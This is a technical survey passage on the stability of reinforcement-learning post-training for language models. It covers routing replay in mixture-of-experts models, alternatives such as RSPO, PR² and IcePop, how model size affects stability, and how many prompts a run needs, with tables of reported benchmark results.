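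R3 reduced the KL divergence from about 0.0015 to 0.00075, which removed nearly 90% of its excess over the dense model's. It also prevented collapse in every setting that Ma and colleagues tried. The table shows the best score in each run.

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics, 8 updates per batch | 48.8%, collapsed at step 120 | 68.1%, no collapse |
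| The same, 1 update per batch | 62.2%, collapsed at step 60 | 71.8%, no collapse |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics, 1 update per batch | 61.7%, collapsed at step 105 | 70.7%, no collapse |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | 31.8%, collapsed at step 90 | 38.6%, no collapse |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.6%, collapsed at step 100 | 26.4%, no collapse |

With one update per batch, truncated importance sampling delayed the fine-tuned model's collapse to step 105 and prevented the base model from collapsing. Adding it to R3 brought no clear gain. The evidence for R3 is consistent, but the Qwen mathematics runs stopped at 180 steps, so they cannot rule out a later collapse.

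R3 makes less difference when a run is already stable. *Relax* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, reports that R3 cut the mismatch by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that the reward followed the same curve with and without R3.

How much R3 slows training depends on how the system moves the recorded choices. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3.45%. In *Relax*, R3 made each step 32% longer in one widely used framework and 1.9% longer in the paper's own system. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 experts in each of 48 layers, so the system records 384 choices per token. The number of recorded choices is much larger in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from Xiaomi, which co-developed R3. The larger of its two models picks 8 of 384 experts in each of 69 layers, or 552 choices per token. At 2.7 billion tokens per step, the low end of the reported range, that comes to about 1.5 trillion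 recorded choices per step.

### The objection to replay

Replaying recorded routes changes which experts a token trains. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the current router would choose an expert but the replayed set excludes it, the token gives no direct gradient to that expert or to the router's score for it. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that recorded routes become more outdated with every update, so training can neglect the experts that the router has begun to favor. Replay reduces those experts' training but may not stop it, because they can still learn from other tokens.

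Training without replay can also update the wrong experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training framework, gives the example of an engine that uses experts 2 and 7 for a token. If the trainer replaces expert 7 with another, it updates an expert that didn't help generate the token and fails to update expert 7, which did.

Jin and colleagues prove that replay can bias the gradient relative to the trainer's current routing. But when mismatch is the only problem, the trainer's routing isn't clearly the right standard, because the engine generates the rollouts and usually serves the finished model. Their objection to replay is stronger after several updates, when it's possible that neither program would still choose the recorded experts.

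The experiments of Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that replay nevertheless helps most when rollouts are stale. With more than one update per batch, their 30B runs needed replay as well as clipping to stay stable. The effect also depended on the form of replay:

- With one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve scores. Even with R3, a run without an importance-sampling correction collapsed quickly.
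- With two updates, the original form of replay worked better than R3. With four or eight, R3 worked better, and the original form did not keep training stable at the higher settings.

They hypothesize that the bias outweighs the benefit of replay when rollouts are fresh, and that the reverse is true when rollouts are stale.

The first result conflicts with Ma and colleagues' finding that R3 alone prevented collapse with one update per batch. Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that the earlier runs were too short, or that their BF16 engine made the test too easy. The second explanation is plausible because R3 keeps the choice of experts the same in training and inference but doesn't remove the rounding errors inside them. A team with an FP8 engine therefore has good reason to combine R3 with a correction for the remaining mismatch.

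Asynchronous training adds differences that R3 can't remove. *Miles v0.1* leaves R3 optional for this reason, and its reference run for the GLM-5.2 model doesn't use R3. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), GRPO with R3 reached a best AIME'24 score of 31.8% at a lag of 1 and 29.6% at a lag of 8. GSPO with R3 reached 34.0% and 33.1% at the same lags. These gaps are too small to show why the methods differ.

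### Alternatives to replaying old routes

The most direct way to limit drift is to freeze the router. Xiaomi did this for MiMo-V2.6 and also used R3. But *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that neither freezing nor replay made training satisfactorily stable in a model with 385 million parameters. That model used only one expert per token in each layer, so the result may not apply to larger models that use several per token.

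#### Giving less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted

Zhang, Wu and colleagues' method, Router-Shift Policy Optimization (RSPO), lets the router choose freely but reduces a token's weight if its routing has changed. The weight is

$$\gamma_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\log r_{\theta}^{(l,k)} - \log r_{\text{old}}^{(l,k)}\right|\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $r^{(l,k)}$ is the router's probability for the $k$-th expert that the old policy used in layer $l$. If these probabilities typically change by a factor of 1.1, the weight is 0.91. If they change by a factor of 2, it is 0.5. A minimum weight keeps tokens from losing all influence. Minimums of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, while 0.2 slowed learning.

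Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 77.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with RSPO, 76.4% with GSPO and 71.5% with GRPO. It had scored 74.2% before training, so GRPO made it worse. RSPO's lead over GSPO is too small to matter much. *PADD* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that RSPO only partly reduced router drift.

#### Predicting the next routes

PR², or Predictive Routing Replay, also replays recorded routes, but it tries to record routes that the router will still select after the next few updates. A small predictor in each layer adds a correction to the router's scores before the layer selects its experts. The system records that selection, and the trainer replays it with the predictor switched off. The predictor then learns from the difference between its prediction and the updated router's scores.

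With two updates per batch, PR² averaged 46.8% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 37.6% for the original form of replay and 34.7% for GRPO. With eight updates, the scores were 41.9%, 33.7% and 30.3%. At the end of training with two updates per batch, the recorded and current experts matched exactly in 91.5% of cases with PR² and 88.8% with the original replay, a small improvement in routing compared with the 9-point gain in score. On two other models, PR² scored between 0.2 and 3.4 points higher than replay, which may be a better guide to its usual benefit.

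#### Filtering out answers with high drift

Router Drift Control (RDC), the method of Jin and colleagues, drops the rollouts with the largest routing differences and lets the trainer use its own routing on the rest. It calculates the share of expert choices that went to each expert, $u_l(e)$, in the engine and in the trainer, and averages the difference over layers:

$$D(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{2}\sum_e \left|u_l^{\text{rollout}}(e) - u_l^{\text{train}}(e)\right|$$

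If one expert's share falls from 10% to 6% and another's rises by 4 points, the difference for that layer is 0.04. The method drops the 8% of rollouts with the highest scores among those of similar length. Because the method compares totals, it misses switches that cancel out, such as when one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with an FP8 engine. The table averages the best AIME'24 and AIME'25 scores.

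| Setting | GRPO | R3 | Truncation | Truncation with RDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 71.5% | 70.2% | 75.7% | 75.5% |
| 16 updates per batch | 46.7% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Asynchronous | 57.1% | 60.9% | 59.9% | 65.4% |

Jin and colleagues tested R3 without truncation but RDC with it, so their results don't show that filtering is better than replay. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, where filtering made no difference with fresh rollouts but added more than 5 points with stale ones. They do not report a run that dropped 8% of rollouts at random, which would show whether the drift score identifies the right ones to drop.

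### IcePop and the trillion-parameter run

*Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how Inclusion AI's Ling Team trained Ring-1T, a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active for each token. With plain GRPO, the gradient and the mismatch between engine and trainer both grew rapidly. The team gives a theorem that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a fixed percentage at each step. At 1% per step, it would double in about 70 steps.

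Their method, IcePop, multiplies each token's GRPO term by

$$M(w_t) = \begin{cases} w_t & \text{if } 0.5 \le w_t \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $w_t$ is the trainer's probability divided by the engine's under the same weights. Truncated importance sampling reduces a weight of 40 to 2, whereas IcePop drops the token. IcePop also drops tokens with very low weights, which truncation would keep. In effect, it treats an extreme disagreement as a sign that the token's gradient is unreliable.

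With IcePop, the mismatch and gradient stayed under control. A smaller model, with 16.8 billion total and 0.75 billion active parameters, also scored higher on AIME'25 with IcePop than with truncation. The report says the remaining mismatch could still cause instability. It also lists GRPO, not IcePop, for a second training stage with answers half as long, so plain GRPO may have been stable enough there despite the model's size.

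### How biased token weights make the mismatch grow

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, investigated why the mismatch grows. In reward hacking, a policy exploits a flaw in the reward. Objective-level hacking exploits a flaw in how the training objective weights tokens. If errors in the weights are correlated with tokens' contributions to the objective, they add an unintended term:

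$$\Delta J \approx \sum_{i,t} \mathrm{Cov}\big(X_{i,t},\ 1/w_{i,t}\big)$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in rollout $i$. Training then increases this term along with the reward.

In training runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mismatch was measured as the standard deviation of $w_{i,t}$. Truncated importance sampling, which corrects much of the bias, slowed the mismatch's growth, while tighter token-level clipping sped it up. With GSPO, the mismatch did not grow abnormally.

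In the most convincing test, Dong, Fu and colleagues started from this stable GSPO set-up and increased the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1, multiplying it by 1.2, 2 or 3 in separate runs. The mismatch began to grow in all three runs, and it grew faster with larger multipliers. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made it grow. Random changes that averaged to zero did not make it grow, so the cause was bias rather than noise.

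This result shows that training can amplify the measured mismatch. The software and number format stayed the same, so the change in token weights must have triggered the growth. But entropy also behaved abnormally in these runs, and higher entropy alone can widen the measured gaps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase is numerical.

In the same study, the mismatch rose by only about 2% in a dense 7B model, from 0.01059 to 0.01081. Over the same number of updates, it rose by 88% in the 30B model, from 0.01418 to 0.02664. The researchers suggest that switches between experts allow the mismatch to grow more. The two models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of routing.

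### Why sequence-level ratios help

When the model switches experts, one token can get an extreme importance ratio, and GRPO's clipping doesn't limit it if the rollout's reward is below average. GSPO gives all tokens in a rollout the same weight, so the switch can't make one token dominate.

Averaging also reduces the effect of an extreme token ratio on clipping, as *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues, but mainly in long answers. In a 10,000-token answer, one ratio of 10 raises the average ratio by about 0.02%, which is within the usual GSPO limit of 0.04%. In a 1,000-token answer, it raises the average by 0.23%, which exceeds the limit. GSPO clips far more tokens than GRPO. In the experiments of Dong, Fu and colleagues, it clipped 9% to 15% of tokens, compared with less than 0.4% for token-level clipping. Its advantage comes from equal treatment of the tokens it keeps.

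Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that GSPO trained a 30B model stably without replay, while GRPO needed replay to converge normally. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GSPO also ran for 180 steps without collapsing. Verma recommends sequence-level ratios as the safer default for mixture-of-experts models, after a token-level GRPO run on a 30B model failed at step 10. He adds that GRPO can work with a low learning rate and enough rollouts. GSPO does not guarantee stability, however, as Khatri and colleagues' failed restarts showed.

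### Total and active parameters

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total parameters, which include every expert, or by its active parameters, which are only those that process a given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. That is nearly four times as many total parameters as the dense Qwen3-8B has, but less than half as many active ones. MiMo-V2.6 has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion, or about 4%, are active.

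If a mixture-of-experts model collapses and a smaller dense model doesn't, the difference could therefore come from routing rather than scale. The R3 experiments support this explanation, because replay changed the routing of a 30-billion-parameter model without changing its size, and this removed most of the extra mismatch and prevented collapse. Even a very small mixture-of-experts model can be unstable. GRPO collapsed on the 385-million-parameter model of Zhang, Wu and colleagues, while Khatri and colleagues trained a much larger one stably with CISPO.

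Model size can still matter through routing, because a model with more layers has more places where a token can switch experts. Zheng, Liu and colleagues report greater drift in deeper models. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of a switch, 38% of tokens would have at least one in a 48-layer model and 50% in a 69-layer one. To separate the effect of size from that of routing, researchers would need to train dense and mixture-of-experts models of several sizes on the same prompts with the same recipe, and match them by both active and total parameters.

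## Whether larger models are more or less stable

In most direct comparisons, larger models have trained more smoothly than smaller ones. This may be due less to their parameter count than to their greater ability at the start of training. The advantage also depends on the training recipe, and some side effects of training seem to be worse in larger models.

### Evidence for smoother training

Khatri and colleagues trained their 8B dense model and Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts and 17 billion active parameters, for more than 7,000 steps each. They link instability to answers being cut off at the length limit. At 768 rollouts per batch, runs typically broke down when 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, and didn't recover without intervention.

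With the final recipe, truncation on the 8B model stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. On Scout, it stayed below 2% throughout and below 1% for more than 90% of steps, and the run showed no instability. Khatri and colleagues suggest that larger models control answer length better and more reliably follow the inserted instruction to stop reasoning. Scout also had a higher fitted ceiling, 0.71 compared with 0.61 for the 8B model at its usual batch size.

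Allowing longer answers can also keep truncation low. When the 8B recipe allowed answers of about 32,000 tokens, truncation rose briefly to 4% and then fell below 2%, close to Scout's level. Also, Scout was stable under one particular recipe, whereas the GSPO runs that restarts couldn't rescue used a larger mixture-of-experts model.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models had to use six search tools to plan trips that met a budget and other constraints. Under all four reward designs, the 7B model's training curve rose faster and more smoothly, while the 1.5B model's fluctuated. With the densest reward, which gives credit for each constraint met, the final success rates were 33.1% for the 1.5B model, 47.0% for the 3B model and 62.8% for the 7B model.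 The 1.5B model's fluctuations were much milder than a collapse, and its success rate still rose from 6.9% to 33.1%.

Size made no difference to when Song and colleagues' 1B and 3B Llama models collapsed.

### How learning speed changes with size

The widest range of sizes is in Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and repeated each configuration three times. Their measure is the test loss $L$, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. It follows

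$$\log L(N, X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $X$ is the amount of compute or training data, and $E(N)$ sets the level of the line. The slope $k(N)$ is the learning efficiency, which depends on size:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$K_{\max}$ is the limit that efficiency approaches in very large models, and $N_0$ is the size at which it reaches half that limit. For the base models up to 32B, with $X$ as compute, the fitted values were $K_{\max} = 0.152$ and $N_0 = 17.4$ billion. These values give an efficiency $k$ of 0.044 at 7B, 0.098 at 32B and 0.122 at 72B. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by $2^{-k}$, so it removes 3.0% of the remaining errors at 7B, 6.6% at 32B and 8.1% at 72B. For an infinitely large model, each doubling would remove 10%.

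Tan and colleagues call this levelling-off in the speed of learning "saturation". The 72B models still reached the lowest loss. Early in training, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model at equal compute because each of its steps uses less compute, so it had taken more of them.

The law does not directly measure stability, but its close fits are indirect evidence that training went well at every size, since a collapse would have moved results away from the fitted line. The spread between repeated runs measures stability more directly, but some of it comes from evaluation because the test had only 500 problems. If each evaluation used one answer per problem, sampling noise could add a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/500}$, where $p$ is the score. The table compares this limit with the measured spread for the instruction-tuned models.

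| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between repeats, in points | Most that sampling noise could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 5.4% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 56.8% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 1B | 5.5% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 11.6% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0% | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.0% | 4.2 | 2.2 |

Sampling noise could account for all of the spread in the Qwen models, so those figures don't show whether larger models vary more. The spread at Llama 70B is nearly twice the most that sampling noise could produce, so the 70B runs probably did differ from one another, and by more than the runs of smaller Llama models.

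That does not show that large models are unstable. Three repeats give a poor estimate of the spread, and the figures appear to be averages over all of training. If one run is a few steps behind another, the gap between them will be larger for a model that learns quickly. In Zheng and colleagues' code runs, by contrast, the spread was smaller at 32B than at 7B.

### Evidence for greater risk

All prompts update the same weights, so learning to solve one problem can make a model worse at another. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call this negative interference. If a small update trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by about

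$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. Suppose $y$ is correct, so its advantage is positive. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and $y'$ becomes less likely, even if it's also correct.

Nguyen and colleagues sampled four answers to each training problem from the model before GRPO training, then tracked the probability of the correct ones during training. Updates increasingly made these answers less likely, more severely in Qwen2.5-Math-7B than in the 1.5B version.

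Neither model collapsed, and first-attempt accuracy rose on all four benchmarks at both sizes. But the share of problems that the models solved at least once in many attempts mostly fell. Nguyen and colleagues report that this loss tends to be worse in larger models, but their results are mixed. The 7B model lost more than the 1.5B model on three benchmarks but gained 2.9 points on AIME'24. Its average loss was 3.9 points, compared with 4.5 for the 1.5B model. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so these averages can't establish which size loses more. Llama-3.2-3B lost 23 points on AIME'25, far more than either Qwen model, so the model family may matter more than size.

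Larger models also start with more ability on tasks outside the training set, which they can lose during training. Wu and colleagues tested their travel planners on seven sets of factual questions. Compared with the supervised checkpoint, training with the densest reward raised the average score from 11.5% to 24.3% at 1.5B and from 30.7% to 31.6% at 3B, but lowered it from 41.9% to 36.7% at 7B. The 7B model's success at travel planning more than tripled in the same run, so monitoring only that task would not have revealed the decline. With a reward that gave credit only for meeting whole groups of constraints, the 7B model avoided the decline and scored 42.9%.

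When Tan and colleagues tested their mathematics models on logic puzzles, they similarly found that the larger models' scores fell during training, most clearly at 14B.

### Learned reward models and the size of the policy

Earlier concerns about size were partly about the reward model. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, reports using a 6B reward model even for the 175B policy, both to save compute and because training a 175B reward model could be unstable. That instability arose in supervised training on human preferences, before RL began, so it isn't evidence that a 175B policy is unstable.

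*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that increasing the reward model from 9 to 32 billion parameters brought modest gains in policy training. A larger reward model could memorize mistakes in noisy preference data, which would give the policy more errors to exploit, but at these sizes any extra overfitting didn't outweigh the benefit of a more accurate reward model.

Over-optimization is a separate problem, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a second reward model as the standard of real quality. They found that, with the first reward model held fixed, larger policies gained less from training but were no more prone to over-optimization. Hou and colleagues later compared policies with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and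 also found that the larger ones gained less.

A smaller gain doesn't mean a less stable run. A strong policy may have less to learn because its answers are already close to the best that a fixed reward model can distinguish. This limit doesn't apply in the same way to verifiable rewards, because an exact answer check is equally accurate for large and small policies.

### Why the comparisons do not isolate size

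The same prompts are easier for a stronger model. After supervised fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model succeeded on 6.9% of test tasks and their 7B model on 19.7%. If every training prompt had the same success rate, all eight rollouts would fail in 56% of groups at 1.5B and in 17% at 7B. Under a reward for complete success only, those groups provide no training signal, so the smaller model would learn from about half as many useful groups per batch. That would be enough to make its training curve noisier even if parameter count had no direct effect.

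Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, show that the reliability of RL fine-tuning can vary even when model size doesn't. They pretrained a 1B model and ran GRPO on its intermediate checkpoints, using school mathematics problems. For some checkpoints with between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some seeds improved greatly and others not at all. The checkpoints were all the same size, so something else must have caused the failures, probably too little pretraining.

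The same study tested the effect of size by pretraining a 4B model on the same 50 billion tokens. On harder mathematics, the 4B model scored higher than the 1B model both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the 1B model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.

Tan and colleagues found that larger models learn more efficiently, but they measured a different quantity. Their slope is the proportional fall in errors as compute grows, while Bansal and colleagues compare the total improvement once training has converged. The 4B model had also seen only 12.5 tokens per parameter in pretraining, compared with 50 for the 1B model, so a larger model with enough pretraining might gain more.

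Another problem is that some studies use the same learning rate for models of different sizes. Tan and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ at every size from 0.5B to 72B, Nguyen and colleagues used it for both Qwen models, and Wu and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for all of theirs. With the usual optimizers, each step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the model. A wider layer adds up more of these changes, so the same rate can alter its output more. Henderson and colleagues' larger robot-control network was an extreme case of this effect. A rate that suits a 7B model may therefore be too high for a 70B one, and lowering the rate may be enough to stabilize an unstable large run.

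Models of different sizes often differ in other ways too:

- Scout and the 8B model have different architectures, so their comparison includes the effects of routing.
- The two smaller Llama models in Tan and colleagues' tests come from a later release than the two larger ones.
- Wu and colleagues gave the 1.5B model six passes of supervised fine-tuning and the others four. Extra passes can lower entropy before RL starts.

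Researchers also rarely repeat large runs. Khatri and colleagues ran the 8B recipe three times but report a single main run for Scout. One successful run rules out only collapse rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. Selective reporting can also hide failures. Bansal and colleagues state that their main results for the early checkpoints include only the runs that improved. A team that abandons a large run after a collapse has less reason to report it, so published results probably make large models look more reliable than they are.

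A fair test would compare models from one family, all pretrained on the same amount of data per parameter, and tune the learning rate separately at each size. It would also choose prompts so that every model starts with a similar success rate, and repeat each run with several seeds.

### What a small trial run can predict

A small run can expose faults that have little to do with model size, such as a loophole in the answer check or a rollout engine that returns the wrong probabilities. It can also help predict how fast a larger model will learn. Tan and colleagues fitted their law to base models up to 32B and predicted a slope of 0.122 for the 72B model. A second fit, based on the early part of training, gives 0.114.

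The formula gives the slope but not $E(N)$, so a team still has to measure the large model's starting level. The constants also differ between model families. For instruction-tuned models, the same kind of fit gave a $K_{\max}$ of 0.144 for Qwen2.5 and 0.074 for Llama 3, so a small Llama run is little help in predicting a large Qwen run.

The training recipe that works best for a small model may not work best for a larger one. The table shows success rates from Wu and colleagues' travel-planning runs. The staged reward starts dense and ends by rewarding only complete success. The ARPO algorithm samples extra branches where the model is uncertain.

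| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, dense reward | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, staged reward | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |
| GRPO, reward for whole groups of constraints | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| ARPO | 37.5% | 47.5% | 58.3% |

A team that tuned its recipe at 1.5B would choose ARPO, which did worse than plain GRPO at 7B and took about 50% more GPU time. Model size doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the ARPO runs used the reward for groups of constraints at 1.5B and 3B but the dense reward at 7B. The table also has only one result per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The best reward also changed between 3B and 7B, and that comparison is cleaner.

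A safeguard that seems unnecessary in a small trial can matter in a larger run. The FP32 output layer made little difference in Khatri and colleagues' final recipe at 8B but improved the results on Scout. Dropping such a safeguard because a small run succeeded without it would save little compute and could put a much larger run at risk.

A trial with a small model is more informative if it keeps the conditions that affect stability the same as in the planned run, including answer length, number format and lag. The original prompts may be too hard for the small model, so a team can give it easier ones that bring its success rate close to what the large model will have on the originals. A dense model can't test routing, so a planned mixture-of-experts run needs a trial with a smaller mixture-of-experts model.

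Some checks take little enough compute to run on the large model itself. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints generally scored higher after RL if they had solved more problems within a given number of attempts beforehand. Measuring this requires only sampling answers from the model, and it shows whether the model will find correct answers to reinforce.

The next step is a short run of the large model. Khatri and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of Scout's training, and it closely matched the results up to 45,000. They leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting, because early progress follows a different pattern. When fitted to the first half of the longest 8B run, the S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off, while a power law predicted 1.0.

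Such a fit predicts the score only if training stays stable. Khatri and colleagues' baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when truncation passed 10%, and the version with CISPO lasted until about 7,000. A 3,000 GPU-hour trial would have ended before either failure. If truncation rises during the trial, a longer answer limit or a larger batch is worth testing before the full run.

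## How many prompts a run needs, and how often they can be repeated

Some models improve greatly when trained on a single prompt, while others need at least 500. The number needed depends mostly on what the model can do before training.

### Training on one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extensive pretraining on mathematics. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight answers per copy, or 1,024 per step. Training on the best single problem raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with 1,209 problems. Its average across six benchmarks was 35.7% with one problem and 35.9% with all 1,209.

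To choose the problem, they trained on the full set for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied. But the choice was not critical, since most of the other problems they tried raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The exceptions were two problems that the model almost never solved, which raised it by 18 and 9 points.

The most closely studied problem is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Its stored answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%. At that 6% success rate, about 41% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one rewarded answer, so the problem gave a usable signal from the start.

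Training accuracy on this problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but the average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, the model had overfitted its only training prompt, the sail problem, and its answers to that problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it still scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860.

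It isn't clear why the model kept improving, because the reward gives no gradient when all eight answers in a group are correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus kept the model trying new solutions, while the reward corrected the attempts that went wrong. Without the bonus, the test score improved little after step 150. Adding the bonus raised the MATH500 score from 70.8% to 74.8%, and tripling its weight gave 73.6%. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best test score, so differences of a few points may be noise.

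### How much of the gain was format correction

Much of the improvement came from formatting answers properly, which has little to do with mathematics. In another test, the model earned a reward for any answer from which the checker could extract a final result, right or wrong. This format reward alone raised the MATH500 score to 65.4% with the sail problem and 65.0% with all 1,209 problems. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem raised it to 72.8%. The format reward therefore accounts for 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, or 80%. Across the six benchmarks, it accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

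Format here includes finishing the answer, as well as putting the result in the right place. When a second language model checked for a correct result anywhere in the untrained model's answers, it found one in 35.8% of them, almost the same as the official score, so the official scoring had missed few correct results because they were in the wrong place. About 40% of the untrained model's MATH500 answers ended in repetition, which could keep it from reaching a result, and training taught it to finish.

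The gain from the full set of 1,209 examples also came mostly from format, so one example matched it partly because the full set taught the model little else. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites findings by Shao and colleagues that one-example training, random rewards and format rewards all helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more than OLMo2 or Llama 3. According to the review, test problems in a model's training data can inflate such gains.

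### What the model can already do

Wang and colleagues also trained other models on small sets. The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks.

| Model | Before RL | 1 prompt | 4 prompts | 16 prompts | 1,209 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

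Training on one prompt gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 87% of the gain it got from the full set, but gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B only 65%. The distilled model, which had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers, got 59%. The distilled model's score began to fall after about 100 steps with one prompt, but kept improving for longer with 4 or 16 prompts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was less stable. Its score began to fall before step 200 in almost every set-up, although it stayed stable for longer with the full set than with a few prompts.

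*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one-example training worked only on tasks that already suited the model. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.2% with one example and 71.0% with the full set.

The most systematic comparison comes from Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They drew sets of 8 to 2,048 prompts at random from problems that each model had solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts. They recorded the saturation step, the first step at which training reward reached 99% of its maximum.

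When trained on eight mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps with a gain of 29.7 points on MATH500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps with a gain of 10.8 points. The number of prompts hardly affected the Qwen models' scores in mathematics and science, but Llama needed at least 512 prompts to generalize well.

Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's fast saturation to memorization. Using a language model as a judge, they found that Llama often gave correct answers after reasoning that did not support them. Its answers were also more varied than Qwen's, so lack of variety was not the problem. After they continued pretraining the Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, it could learn from eight prompts. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect, so the model needed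 better reasoning skills rather than more RL prompts.

Fast saturation is therefore a warning sign only when comparing prompt sets of the same size. A model will usually master a single prompt quickly, as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did with the sail problem, and can still generalize.

### Repeating a larger set

Most teams have hundreds or thousands of prompts and need to know how often they can repeat them. If a run makes $M$ updates with $B_p$ prompts each, drawn from a pool of $D$ distinct prompts, the reuse factor is

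$$\tau = \frac{B_p M}{D}$$

Tan and colleagues kept the total number of prompt uses, $B_p M$, fixed and varied the number of distinct prompts, $D$. Every subset had the same mix of difficulty, and each run went from easier problems to harder ones. The final test loss was not significantly worse up to a reuse factor of 25, but at 100 the model clearly overfitted. With 50,000 prompt uses, 2,000 distinct prompts would therefore work about as well as 50,000, while 500 would be too few.

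The one-example runs far exceeded this limit. By step 1,400, the model had trained on the sail problem about 180,000 times, and its test score had not suffered. So the reuse factor alone can't predict overfitting. A likely reason is that learning to finish an answer doesn't require varied problems. A single solved prompt also soon stops providing much gradient, whereas a pool of several hundred still contains unsolved problems whose answers the model can memorize.

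The size of the prompt pool also limits how many rollouts per prompt are useful. Cheng and colleagues compared training sets of 6,000 and 500 problems. With 6,000, performance on validation problems kept improving up to 512 rollouts per prompt. With 500, it was best at 256 rollouts, and 512 led to overfitting.

Extra rollouts give a more precise gradient for the same prompts, without making a step use any prompt more often. The learning rate in their recipe also rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ when the number of rollouts doubles. Either change could make the model fit a small prompt set faster. For small sets, they recommend more prompts per batch, fewer rollouts per prompt and fewer updates.

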